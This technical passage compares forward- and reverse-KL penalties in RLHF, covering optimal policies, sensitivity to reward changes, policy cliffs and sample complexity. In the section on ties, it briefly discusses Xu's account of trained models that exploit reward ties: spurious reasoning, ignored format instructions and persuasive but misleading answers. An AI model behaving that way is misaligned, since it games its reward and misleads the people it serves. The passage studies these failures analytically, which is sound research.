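where r_min is the lowest reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no response falls below one eleventh of its reference probability. The corresponding floor for the Gibbs policy is exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β), or about one part in 22,000. As β shrinks, the forward-KL floor falls roughly in proportion to β, while the Gibbs floor falls exponentially.

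Frankston and Howard give an example in which a game-playing program chooses between moves worth −3 and 2, with no initial preference. Their search settings correspond to β = 0.045. The forward-KL policy still plays the losing move 0.445% of the time, almost exactly the floor, whereas the Gibbs policy would play it with probability around 10⁻⁴⁹.

The floor applies to good and bad responses alike. Suppose 1 in 100 of the reference policy's responses contains an insult, and insults receive the lowest reward. With β = 0.1 and the same range of rewards, at least 1 in 1,100 of the forward-KL policy's responses will contain an insult, however reliable the reward is. Under the reverse penalty, the rate could fall to about 1 in 2 million. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour completely would have to use a very small β or a different penalty.

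### Odds that depend on the other responses

For two responses a and b,

π_fwd(a)/π_fwd(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))·(λ − r(b))/(λ − r(a)).

Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference, as they do under the Gibbs policy. When their rewards differ, their odds depend on λ, and therefore on the rewards and reference probabilities of all the other responses.

At β = 0.5, C is 1.77 times as likely as A. If B's reward rises from 0.5 to 1, λ rises from 1.104 to 1.262 and the policy becomes (0.238, 0.572, 0.191). C is now 0.80 times as likely as A, although neither response's reward has changed. Under the Gibbs policy, C would be 1.23 times as likely as A both before and after the change. An evaluator who looks only at how training changed the probability ratio of two responses can therefore recover their reward difference under the reverse penalty, but not under the forward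 penalty without knowing λ.

Training in stages also works differently under the forward penalty. If a second round uses the first round's policy as its reference, the two rounds together multiply each original reference probability by two factors of the form β/(λ − r), with a different λ in each. A single round with the original reference and reward can't produce the resulting policy at any β.

The policy does keep its form when we look at one token at a time. Let w(s) be the factor by which training has changed the total probability of responses that begin with s. Among those responses, the optimal policy is again a forward-KL policy with the same λ, but with penalty strength β/w(s). The penalty is therefore weaker after a beginning that training has made more likely. In the earlier example of safe and risky approaches, with β = 0.1, the forward-KL policy takes the risky approach 90% of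 the time, which is 1.81 times the reference's rate. The Gibbs policy takes it 98% of the time. Under the forward-KL policy, the penalty strength for the rest of a risky answer is about 0.055, and the risky approach succeeds 97% of the time, up from 40% under the reference.

### Responses that the reference rarely or never gives

Since λ exceeds r_max, the identity E[r] = λ − β means that the forward-KL policy's average reward is within β of the maximum, however rarely the reference policy gives the best response. The Gibbs policy's average reward is guaranteed only to be within β·log(1/π_ref(best response)) of the maximum, and this bound grows as the best response becomes rarer.

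With rewards of 0 and 1, the forward-KL policy's success rate is

½·(1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)).

If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, then at β = 0.1 the forward KL policy solves it 90% of the time, while the Gibbs policy solves it about 2% of the time. Forward KL barely penalises new behaviour, so a rare response that the reward wrongly scores highest gains just as much probability.

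As p approaches zero, the success rate in the formula approaches 1 − β, not zero. This suggests that a forward-KL policy can give responses that the reference never gives, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the condition for this. Add to the running example a response D that the reference never gives, and let β = 0.5. If D's reward is below 1.104, the value of λ without D, the policy gives D zero probability, even if D's reward is higher than C's. If D's reward is 1.5, λ rises to 1.5. The formula then assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.55 goes to D. If several such responses tied for the highest reward, any division of the remainder among them would be equally good.

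Daunas and colleagues argue instead that the forward penalty, like the reverse one, always confines the solution to responses the reference covers. The example with D is a counterexample, since the policy that uses D scores 0.566 and the best policy without it scores only 0.417. Their formula for the solution is still correct when no response the reference doesn't cover has a reward above λ. The disagreement matters little in practice for language models, because they normally give every response some probability, and the forward penalty treats a probability of one in a billion almost like zero.

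Developers can also widen the coverage by using several reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that a weighted sum of forward penalties equals, apart from a constant, one forward penalty towards the weighted average of the references. With reverse penalties, the equivalent reference is a normalised geometric mean. A response that one reference never gives has probability zero under the geometric mean, but it has positive probability under the weighted average if another reference gives it.

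### The general formula for f-divergences

The same derivation works for any f-divergence penalty with a differentiable f. The objective is the average reward minus β times the average of f(w(y)) under the reference, and setting its derivative to zero gives r(y) − β·f′(w(y)) = λ. Hence

w(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of the derivative of f.

| Penalty | f(w) | f′(w) | Optimal probability ratio w |
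|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | w log w | log w + 1 | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) |
| Forward KL | −log w | −1/w | β/(λ − r) |
| Hellinger | 2 − 2√w | −1/√w | β²/(λ − r)² |
| χ² (chi-squared) | (w − 1)²/2 | w − 1 | 1 − (λ − r)/β, or 0 if this is negative |

The first row is the Gibbs policy with its normaliser written differently, since λ = β·log Z − β. It is the only row in which λ separates out as a common factor, so the odds between two responses don't depend on the other responses. In the first three rows, f′(w) goes to minus infinity as w approaches zero, so the optimal policy gives positive probability to every response that the reference can give. The χ² penalty has a finite slope at zero, and its optimal policy drops every response whose reward is more than β below λ.

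For small movements, only the curvature of f at w = 1, f″(1), matters. It is 1 in every row except the Hellinger one, where it is ½, so a Hellinger penalty with β = 1 resists small movements about as much as a KL penalty with β = 0.5. This difference alone can make comparisons between divergences at the same β misleading.

For most choices of f, λ has no explicit formula. In *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026) use a differential equation to describe how λ varies with the penalty strength, and use its properties to build a numerical algorithm.

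### Turning one penalty into the other

A change of reward makes the reverse penalty produce the forward-KL policy. If we replace r(y) with

r̃(y) = −β·log(λ − r(y)),

then exp(r̃(y)/β) = 1/(λ − r(y)), and the Gibbs policy for r̃ at the same β is exactly π_fwd.

The new reward increases with the old one, so it preserves the ranking of responses. It is also convex, so it stretches differences near the top of the scale relative to those lower down. In the running example at β = 0.1, the original rewards are 0.5 apart, while the transformed gaps are 0.068 between A and B and 0.381 between B and C. The slope of the transformation at each reward is the probability ratio, β/(λ − r(y)), so the transformation stretches small reward differences around responses that gain probability and compresses them around responses that lose it.

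The conversion also works in the other direction. Under the forward penalty, the reward −β·Z·exp(−r(y)/β) produces the Gibbs policy for r. This reward is a concave function of r that levels off as r increases. *Equivalence of Empirical Risk Minimization to Regularization on the Family of f-Divergences* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to other pairs of f-divergences, under mild conditions on f.

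The direction of the penalty therefore determines how the policy responds to a given reward, but not which policies are possible when the developer is free to choose the reward. The equivalence is of limited use for training, because r̃ depends on λ, which differs between prompts and which we can calculate only if we already know the rewards and reference probabilities. It also holds only at the optimum. Suboptimal policies can rank differently under the two objectives, so a training run that stops early may produce a different policy under each.

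### Earlier appearances

The forward-KL policy appeared in research on games before language model researchers took it up. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, simulates many continuations before each move. Each simulation starts with the move that has the highest value of

Q + c·π_θ·√N/(1 + n),

where Q is the move's estimated value, π_θ the probability that a neural network gives it in advance, n the number of simulations it has already received, N the total and c a constant. The developers designed this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues noticed that, if we write it in terms of each move's share π̂ of the simulations, it becomes Q + β·π_θ/π̂, with β shrinking roughly as 1/√N. This is the left-hand side of the optimality condition for the forward penalty. AlphaZero thus gives each simulation to the move whose share is most worth increasing, and the shares approach the forward-KL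 policy. A similar analysis of UCT, another common search rule, leads to the Hellinger penalty.

The researchers then replaced the shares with the exact policy in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. The change helped most when the program could run few simulations per move. On one of four simulated robot tasks, the new version scored 644 against the original's 533, and on the other three the two versions scored about the same. These experiments compare an exact solution with an approximation to the same solution, so they aren't evidence that a forward penalty is better than a reverse one.

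Frankston and Howard use the exact policy at every position in the search tree. Their networks matched the quality of networks trained in the AlphaZero style, in about a third of the training time. The speedup comes mainly from evaluating many positions at once, which is possible because the program can calculate the policy at each position from the estimated values and prior probabilities there.

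Statisticians arrived at the formula through empirical risk minimisation, in which a learner looks for models with a low average error on the training data, and a penalty towards a reference distribution over models limits overfitting. The error takes the place of the negative reward. *Analysis of the Relative Entropy Asymmetry in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2023) compares the two KL directions, and is the first, shorter version of the work that Daunas and colleagues published in full in 2024. In their simulations, the reverse penalty generalised better to new data, although the forward penalty's performance was comparable.

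A 2017 paper by Samuel Cohen on decisions under statistical uncertainty inspired the bounds on λ in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, which credits Wang and colleagues with bringing the forward penalty into direct preference optimisation.

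## How far each policy moves when the reward changes

Aminian and colleagues, in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, define a policy's sensitivity as its derivative with respect to the reward function. For the Gibbs policy they obtain

∂π(y)/∂r(y) = π(y)·(1 − π(y))/β.

In the running example with β = 0.5, response C has probability 0.343 and a sensitivity of 0.45. If its reward rises by 0.01, its probability rises by about 0.0045.

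The factor 1 − π(y) in this formula accounts for the change in the normaliser Z when the reward changes. If we held Z fixed, the derivative would be π(y)/β, or 0.69 for C, and the probabilities would no longer sum to one.

For the forward penalty, Aminian and colleagues bound the difference between two policies directly, by assuming that the probability ratios are bounded, instead of differentiating the policy. Differentiating β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)) with respect to r(y), with λ held fixed, gives π(y)²/(β·π_ref(y)), which is 4.61 for C. But λ rises when C's reward does, so the true sensitivity is 0.58, about an eighth as large. Ignoring the normaliser causes a very large error under the forward penalty, compared with a moderate one under the reverse penalty.

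Both expressions cover only changes to a response's own reward. When developers refit a reward model or add a penalty for long answers, many rewards change together, and each change also affects the probabilities of all the other responses. Aminian and colleagues apply the own-reward formula even in this case, which omits those cross-effects, but their final bound on the loss from estimation error still holds when these effects are included.

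### The sensitivity matrix

For response i, π_i is the probability, r_i is the reward and w_i is the probability ratio. We start from the optimality condition for f-divergence penalties with smooth f, r_i − β·f′(w_i) = λ.

Suppose each reward changes by a small amount dr_i. The probabilities then change by dπ_i and λ changes by dλ. The condition must still hold afterwards, so

dr_i − β·f″(w_i)·dπ_i/π_ref,i = dλ.

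Solving for the change in probability gives

dπ_i = s_i·(dr_i − dλ), where s_i = π_ref,i/(β·f″(w_i)).

The quantity s_i is the sensitivity that response i would have if λ stayed fixed. To find dλ, we use the fact that the changes in probability must add up to zero. With S for the sum of all the s_i, this gives dλ = Σ s_j·dr_j/S, a weighted average of the reward changes. A response therefore gains probability only if its reward rises by more than this average. Substituting dλ back in gives the full matrix,

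∂π_i/∂r_j = s_i·(δ_ij − s_j/S),

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same response and 0 otherwise.

The derivation assumes that f is strictly convex and that the policy gives every response positive probability. Both KL penalties meet these conditions whenever the reference gives every response positive probability. The χ² penalty can give a response zero probability, and s_i = 0 for that response until its reward rises enough to make its probability positive.

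For the running example at β = 0.5, the entries are:

| Penalty and reward that rises | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, reward of A | 0.402 | −0.211 | −0.191 |
| Reverse, reward of B | −0.211 | 0.470 | −0.260 |
| Reverse, reward of C | −0.191 | −0.260 | 0.451 |
| Forward, reward of A | 0.235 | −0.019 | −0.215 |
| Forward, reward of B | −0.019 | 0.379 | −0.360 |
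| Forward, reward of C | −0.215 | −0.360 | 0.575 |

Each row sums to zero, apart from rounding, because total probability can't change. Each column also sums to zero, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy. The matrix is symmetric, so C's reward affects A's probability exactly as much as A's reward affects C's. This is because the derivative of the objective's best achievable value with respect to a response's reward is that response's probability. The sensitivities are therefore second derivatives of a single function, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

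When B's reward rises under the reverse penalty, A and C lose probability in proportion to their current probabilities, so 55% of B's gain comes from C. Under the forward penalty, 95% of the gain comes from C, and A's probability barely changes.

The diagonal entries, a response's sensitivity to its own reward, have a useful alternative form:

1/(own sensitivity) = 1/s_i + 1/(S − s_i).

The sensitivity of a response's probability to its own reward is therefore smaller than both s_i and the sum of s_j over the other responses. A response can gain only the probability that the others lose, so its probability can't change much if that sum is small, even if s_i is large.

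The same formula applies to a group of responses if their rewards all rise by the same amount. We add up their s_i and treat the group as one response. This is often the more relevant calculation for language models, because any particular wording has a tiny probability, while correct answers or answers that contain an insult may be common as a group.

We can also calculate the effect on any average. Let g be some property of a response, such as its length. Under the reverse penalty, a small change in rewards moves the average of g by

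Cov(g, dr)/β,

where the covariance is over the Gibbs policy's own responses. Suppose response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and β = 0.1. If a developer subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for every token, the average length falls by about 10 tokens, though the deduction for a 500-token answer is only 0.05. The formula for how average reward rises as the penalty weakens, with the variance of the reward as its rate, is a special case in which the change in reward is proportional to the reward itself. The forward penalty has a similar formula, with S in place of 1/β and a covariance that weights each response by s_i/S instead of its probability.

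### The extra factor of w

The penalties differ only through f″, the curvature of f.

| Penalty | f″(w) | s_i |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1/w | π_i/β |
| Forward KL | 1/w² | π_i·w_i/β |
| Hellinger | 1/(2w^(3/2)) | 2π_i·√w_i/β |
| χ² | 1 | π_ref,i/β |

For the reverse penalty, S = 1/β and the matrix becomes π_i·(δ_ij − π_j)/β. Aminian and colleagues give the diagonal of this matrix. For the forward penalty, s_i = π_i·w_i/β = π_i²/(β·π_ref,i).

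The forward penalty's value of s_i has an extra factor of w_i, the amount by which training has multiplied the response's probability. Its effect is clearest in the change in each probability divided by the probability itself. Under the reverse penalty, this proportional change is (dr_i − dλ)/β, so the same extra reward has the same proportional effect on every response. Under the forward penalty, it is w_i·(dr_i − dλ)/β, so a response that training has made five times as likely reacts five times as strongly as one whose probability has not changed.

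This happens because of the forward objective's imitation bonus, β·π_ref/π. When a response is already far more common than under the reference, the bonus is nearly zero and can't fall much further, so it does little to limit another increase. The bonus is large for a response that has become rare, and it grows quickly if the response becomes rarer still. The derivative of the reverse penalty, β·(log w + 1) with w = π/π_ref, also flattens as w grows, but more slowly.

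This matters to a developer trying to remove a behaviour. In the earlier example, 1% of the reference policy's responses contain an insult, β = 0.1, and the reward is 0 for insults and 1 for everything else. Under the reverse penalty, each further reduction of 0.069 in the reward for insults halves their frequency. Under the forward penalty, the first halving takes a reduction of about 1.1, which is more than the original range of rewards, and the next takes twice as much.

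If we add a χ² term, c·(w − 1)²/2, to the reverse KL's w log w, then s_i becomes π_i/(β·(1 + c·w_i)). This never exceeds π_ref,i/(β·c), so the added term most strongly restrains the responses that have gained most relative to π_ref. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) shows that a mixture of KL and χ² penalties can arise unintentionally. The method it studies penalises each update for drifting from the current policy, and approximates the logarithm of the normaliser instead of computing it. The approximation has the same effect as adding a χ² penalty whose weight depends on the current average reward, and this penalty has most effect when that average is low. The paper also finds that, with few sampled responses, the approximate method is much less sensitive to sampling errors than fitting the properly normalised target.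 Part of that advantage may come from avoiding a noisy estimate of Z rather than from the penalty.

### Which policy is more sensitive

If all the rewards are equal, both policies equal the reference, every w_i is 1, and the two matrices are identical. In the running example with equal rewards and β = 0.5, C's own sensitivity is 0.18 under either penalty. The two policies nearly coincide when the penalty is strong because their matrices are identical at equal rewards.

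With the original rewards (0, 0.5, 1), the comparison depends on β. The table gives C's probability under each policy and how sensitive that probability is to C's reward.

| β | Gibbs policy: probability of C | Own sensitivity | Forward-KL policy: probability of C | Own sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.244 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.343 | 0.451 | 0.480 | 0.575 |
| 0.2 | 0.777 | 0.866 | 0.769 | 0.327 |
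| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.0027 | 0.940 | 0.088 |

The forward-KL policy is more sensitive to reward changes than the reverse-KL policy at β = 1 and 0.5, but less sensitive at 0.2 and 0.1. At β = 0.05 it is more sensitive again, by a factor of about 32.

The row for β = 0.2 is the most informative because both policies give C almost the same probability, but the Gibbs policy is more than twice as sensitive. Under the forward penalty, C has a fixed-λ sensitivity of 29.6. But A and B have fallen to 0.19 and 0.38 times their reference probabilities, and their fixed-λ sensitivities add up to only 0.33. C can gain only the probability that A and B lose, so their low sensitivity limits how far C moves.

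At β = 0.05, by contrast, the Gibbs policy has already moved nearly all of A's and B's probability to C, so C's probability can barely rise further, while the forward-KL policy still gives A and B about 3% each. As β shrinks further, the sensitivity of C falls exponentially under the reverse penalty but only in proportion to β under the forward penalty, where it is about 1.8β.

At β = 0.5, C, the best response, is more sensitive under the forward penalty, while A and B are more sensitive under the reverse penalty. A comparison of the two penalties that reports a single sensitivity would therefore depend on which response it measures.

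The largest differences appear when several good responses are rare under the reference. Let the reference probabilities be (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the rewards (0, 1, 1) and β = 0.1. The two policies are fairly similar, with the Gibbs policy at (0.022, 0.489, 0.489) and the forward-KL policy at (0.100, 0.450, 0.450). But each good response's sensitivity to its own reward is about 2.5 under the reverse penalty and about 1,000 under the forward penalty.

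If the reward for one of two equally good responses rises by 0.0001, the forward-KL policy's probabilities for them change from 45% each to 55% and 35%. The Gibbs policy moves by about 0.025 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.0001 means that people prefer the higher-reward response 50.0025% of the time. It would take about 400 million comparisons to reduce the standard error to 0.0025 percentage points, the size of that difference from 50%.

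Nearly all of this sensitivity is in how the policy divides probability between the two good responses. If both of their rewards rise together, their combined probability increases at a rate of 0.10 per unit of reward under the forward penalty and 0.22 under the reverse penalty. So in this example, the forward-KL policy changes less than the reverse-KL policy in how often it gives a good response, but far more in which good response it gives.

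A single rare response can't produce such an extreme result, because its own sensitivity can't exceed the combined s_i of the others, so at least one other response must also have gained a great deal. This condition probably holds often for language models, since a hard problem that the reference seldom solves usually has many correct solutions, or at least many ways of writing one down.

### What each penalty guarantees

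Under the reverse penalty, own sensitivity never exceeds 1/(4β), because π(1 − π) is at most ¼, which it reaches at π = ½. This limit doesn't depend on the rewards, the reference or the number of responses, and it also applies to groups of responses. At β = 0.1 the limit is 2.5, and the example with two rare responses comes very close to it.

Under the reverse penalty, the Gibbs policy's log-odds formula gives the exact effect of a reward change of any size. The log-odds between two responses move by the change in their reward difference, divided by β. So if no reward changes by more than ε, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ε/β). One factor of exp(ε/β) comes from the response's own reward and the other from the normaliser. With β = 0.1, reward changes of up to 0.01 can alter a probability by at most 22%.

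The total movement, meaning the sum of the absolute changes in probability, has a simpler bound. For small reward changes, it is the average distance of those changes from their mean, divided by β. This is at most ε/β if all the reward changes lie between −ε and ε. Adding up many small steps gives the same limit for larger changes. Because some responses lose exactly the probability that others gain, at most ε/(2β) of the probability moves from one set of responses to another. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 5%.

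No comparable limit holds under the forward penalty unless it takes the reference into account. To prove this, let the reference give two good responses probability q each and a bad response the rest, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and let β be below 1. The forward-KL policy's average reward is always within β of the maximum, so each good response has a probability of at least (1 − β)/2, however small q is. Its s_i is then at least (1 − β)²/(4βq). The other good response has the same value, so the own sensitivity is at least half of this:

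own sensitivity ≥ (1 − β)²/(8βq).

The right-hand side grows without limit as q shrinks. With β = 0.1 and q = 0.001, it is 1,012.5, very close to the actual value.

Under the forward penalty, own sensitivity does have a bound that depends on the reference: it is at most 1/(8β·q_min), where q_min is the smallest reference probability of any response. This follows because s_i is at most π_i²/(β·q_min) and the combined value for the other responses is at most (1 − π_i)²/(β·q_min). Substituting these bounds into the formula for own sensitivity gives an expression that is largest at π_i = ½, where it equals 1/(8β·q_min). If there are only two responses and the reference gives them equal probability, the bound is 1/(4β), the same as for the reverse penalty. The bound is useless for whole responses from a language model, because the least likely response of a hundred tokens may have a probability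 far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The log-odds under the forward penalty also lack the simple rule. Their change is

(w_a·(dr_a − dλ) − w_b·(dr_b − dλ))/β,

which depends on every reward through dλ. Even if neither a's nor b's reward changes, a rise in λ reduces the log-odds of whichever response has the larger probability ratio. In the running example at β = 0.5, this is why raising B's reward makes C less likely relative to A: w is 4.80 for C and only 0.45 for A.

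For anyone who wants stable behaviour, the reverse penalty has the better worst case, but neither penalty can make the policy less sensitive at every value of the reward. If all the rewards except one are fixed, and that one rises from minus infinity to plus infinity, the response's probability goes from 0 to 1 under either penalty. The area under the curve of the response's sensitivity to its own reward is therefore exactly 1 in both cases. If one penalty makes the policy less sensitive than the other does over some range of rewards, it must make the policy more sensitive over another range.

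For the same reason, low sensitivity at the current rewards is good evidence about small changes but poor evidence about large errors, such as a reward model wrongly scoring a response highest. At β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy gives A a probability of about one in 80 million, and the sensitivity of that probability to A's own reward is about 0.00000025. Yet if A's reward rose from 0 to 1, A would receive 86% of the probability. Most of the change would happen around a reward of 0.91, where the sensitivity reaches its maximum of 5. Under the forward-KL policy, the same increase in reward would raise A's probability from about 3% to a similar level, 83%.

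### Ties and the policy cliff

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy can be infinitely sensitive to the reward. If two responses tie for the highest reward and the reward for one rises by 0.000001, the only optimal policy puts all its probability on that response, whatever probability it had before.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies this problem for sequences of decisions, such as writing a chain of reasoning one token at a time. Xu breaks the process that leads from the reward to the policy into steps and asks which steps can turn a small change into a large one. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable value of each action changes by at most ε/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor, the weight below 1 given to each later reward relative to the one before.

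A policy that has to pick the action with the highest value can jump when several actions are tied for best, because even a small change in the rewards can eliminate some of those actions. If the best action is unique, a sufficiently small change leaves it in place, since it can't make a clearly inferior action the best one.

Ties are common with verifiable rewards, since a careful derivation and a lucky guess with an invented justification both receive a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. Xu argues that this explains several known failures, including spurious reasoning and disregard for instructions about length or format. If the reward doesn't cover such behaviour, optimising it does nothing to discourage the behaviour, and a slight flaw in the reward can make the optimal policy favour it. The jumps can also be useful. A small penalty for long answers or a small bonus for correct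 formatting can decide between answers that are otherwise equally good, changing behaviour greatly while barely reducing the main reward.

When training uses several reward models for different kinds of task, Xu combines them into an "effective reward" that can depend on the prompt and the text so far. The same reasoning applies to this combined reward, so how training combines the rewards also affects how stable the policy is.

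This is a convincing account of optimal policies, but it is harder to assess as an explanation of particular failures, because a reward that clearly favours the wrong behaviour would produce the same failures without a tie. This could be true of Xu's example of models that learn to give persuasive but misleading answers, if the people who judged the answers preferred the misleading ones. Training also stops after a finite number of updates, and a policy that hasn't reached the optimum won't necessarily jump when the optimum does.

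Xu proves that entropy regularisation removes the jumps by making the policy Lipschitz continuous in the reward, so the policy changes by at most a constant times the change in the reward. But it also makes the policy more random. An entropy bonus corresponds to a uniform reference policy. For complete responses, the ε/(2β) limit above extends Xu's result to any reference policy.

A policy that varies continuously with the reward can, in practice, still change almost as abruptly as a discontinuous one. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers equally often and a formatting bonus of 0.01 separates them. At β = 0.1, both KL penalties give the favoured answer a probability of 52.5%. At β = 0.001, the Gibbs policy gives it 99.995% and the forward-KL policy 95%. At this smaller β, the limit of ε/(2β) on how much probability can move reaches 100% once rewards change by 0.002.

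Under the forward penalty, a tiny change in reward can greatly change the policy even at moderate values of β. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, with a hundred equally likely correct answers, and let β = 0.1. The forward-KL policy gives each correct answer a probability of about 0.9%. If one of them receives a bonus of 0.00001, its probability jumps to 89%. This happens because λ must exceed the new highest reward, and the resulting increase in λ, though tiny, is many times the previous gap between λ and the rewards of the other correct answers. Under the reverse penalty, the same bonus makes the favoured answer 1.0001 times as likely as before.

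## How reward estimation error becomes policy error

A reward model fitted to n comparisons gives each response y a reward r̂(y) = r(y) + e(y), where r is the true reward and e is the estimation error. Training on r̂ leads to π_fitted, the optimal policy for r̂, instead of π_true, the optimal policy for r. The resulting loss is the objective's value at π_true minus its value at π_fitted, both computed with the true reward.

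For small errors and any f-divergence penalty with a smooth, strictly convex f,

loss ≈ ½·Σ s_i·(e_i − ē)²,

where the weights s_i are the fixed-λ sensitivities from the previous section, S is their sum, and ē = Σ s_i·e_i/S is the weighted average error. Halving every error divides the loss by four, and an error that is the same for every response costs nothing.

### Why the loss is second order

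Let G(r) be the best value that any policy can achieve on the objective with reward r. On the fitted reward, π_fitted achieves G(r̂). Replacing r̂ with r lowers its score by its average error and leaves the penalty unchanged, so

loss = G(r) − G(r̂) + Σ π_fitted,i·e_i.

The first derivatives of G are the optimal policy's probabilities, and its second derivatives are the sensitivities. Expanding G(r) around r̂ gives the first-order term −Σ π_fitted,i·e_i, which cancels the last term above. The second-order term is half the sensitivity matrix multiplied by the error vector on both sides, which gives the formula. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition.

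For the reverse KL penalty, s_i = π_i/β and the loss is approximately Var_π(e)/(2β), where the variance is over the policy's responses. The exact loss, for errors of any size, is β·KL(π_fitted‖π_true), which follows from the identity used to prove the Gibbs policy optimal. In the running example at β = 0.5, overestimating C's reward by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.0023 by either formula. Overestimating it by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.0096, about four times as much.

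For the forward KL penalty, s_i = π_i²/(β·π_ref,i). Each squared error has an extra factor of w_i, so errors count more on responses that training has made much more likely. The earlier example of two equally good responses, each with a reference probability of 0.001, shows how much this can matter. The table gives the loss from overestimating the reward of one of them at β = 0.1.

| Error | Forward KL, second-order formula | Forward KL, exact loss | Reverse KL, exact loss |
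|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000051 | 0.0000047 | 0.000000012 |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |

The forward loss is nearly 400 times the reverse loss with the smaller error, but about 2.5 times with the larger one, where the second-order formula overstates the forward loss by a factor of 160. The formula is accurate only when w_i·e_i is small compared with β. For the good responses, w_i is about 450, so e_i must be small compared with β/450.

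With a reward estimation error of 0.01, the forward-KL policy gives one good response 89% of the probability and the other 1%, instead of 45% each. The loss is still tiny because both responses are equally good and the reference rarely gives either. A small loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy behaves much like the optimal one.

### From squared errors to sample sizes

With n independent observations, the mean squared error of a fitted reward usually falls in proportion to 1/n, so a typical error falls as 1/√n. Without a penalty, the best policy for r̂ can put all its probability on an overestimated response, and the loss can be as large as the error itself. Reducing the loss to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. With the reverse penalty, the loss is proportional to the squared error divided by β, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/(βε) observations.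 If the mean squared error were exactly 1/n, a loss of 0.001 at β = 0.1 would take about 5,000 observations, compared with a million without the penalty.

This advantage disappears when the penalty is weak. If no error exceeds e_max in size, the reverse-KL loss is at most e_max²/(2β). Under any penalty, the loss is also at most 2·e_max, because π_fitted is at least as good as π_true on the fitted reward, and the errors change each policy's score by at most e_max. The quadratic bound is smaller only when e_max is below 4β, which is 0.004 at β = 0.001. A reward difference of 0.004 changes a predicted preference from 50% to 50.1%, so a learned reward is unlikely to be that accurate.

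Theorists study this problem as a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), chooses one action (the response) and receives one reward. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that order 1/(βε) observations are enough for the reverse penalty when ε is small, whereas most earlier analyses gave 1/ε². Their lower bound is the smaller of these two orders, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the class of possible reward functions.

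Their algorithm collects data in two stages. It first scores responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the Gibbs policy for it. The first stage needs enough data to bring every reward error below β, so that this intermediate policy's probabilities are within a constant factor of those that weight the errors in the loss. The algorithm then scores responses from the intermediate policy, to measure the reward where errors add most to the loss, and refits the reward to all the data. The result also holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, but both sample sizes grow by a factor of exp(B), where B is the largest possible reward. When rewards differ greatly, nearly every comparison has the same outcome and provides little information about the size of the difference.

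*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) confirms the two regimes for a fixed dataset. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss falls as 1/√n until n is large compared with 1/β², and as 1/(βn) after that.

### Coverage

The data usually come from the reference policy, but the loss depends on reward errors on the trained policy's responses. For the reverse penalty, the mean squared error under π is at most the largest value of the probability ratio w = π/π_ref times the mean squared error under π_ref. The forward penalty adds another factor of w, so the bound uses the square of the largest ratio. Coverage assumptions limit these ratios, but results differ in which policies the reference must cover.

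Global coverage requires the ratio to be at most C for every possible policy. This is impractical for language models because one possible policy always gives the reference's least likely response, so C must be at least one divided by that response's tiny probability. Local coverage considers only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

With the forward KL, the local condition is hardly weaker than the global one. Mixing any single response into the reference with probability 0.63 produces a forward KL of at most 1 nat, however rare the response is. The reverse KL limits such mixtures more, but a budget of 1 nat still allows a mixing probability of about 0.004 for a response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁹⁷ times its reference probability.

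The data coverage assumption, which Zhao and colleagues use for their two-stage result, is more realistic. It requires that if two reward functions in the class nearly agree on average over the reference policy's responses, they can't differ much on any response. If the reward is a linear function of d features, a suitable reference policy can satisfy this with a coverage constant of order d, even if it gives most individual responses almost no probability. The assumption then depends on how well the reward model generalises, which is hard to check for a neural network.

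When the data are fixed, pessimism can weaken the requirement further. Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract a margin from each fitted reward, larger where the data are sparse, so that the result is very unlikely to exceed the true reward. They show that the reverse-KL loss is then at most 1/β times the mean squared error under π_true, so the reference has to cover only the optimal policy. A lower bound shows that some dependence on this coverage is unavoidable in the worst case.

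Penalties with a strongly convex f, such as χ², need neither pessimism nor coverage. This is because, by the sensitivity formula, s_i is at most π_ref,i/β under χ², so the loss weights errors no more heavily than the reference policy's sampling does. In simulations and a test on images of handwritten digits, changing the reference's coverage affected the loss under the reverse KL penalty but made little difference under χ² once the sample was large enough.

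### Bounds for the forward penalty

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* bounds the loss on the regularised objective when the reward is estimated from n comparisons. The bound shrinks as 1/n for the reverse penalty and as 1/√n for the forward one. Both results assume Bradley–Terry comparisons of the reference policy's responses, rewards between 0 and R_max, a finite class of reward functions that includes the true one, and local coverage in the matching KL direction.

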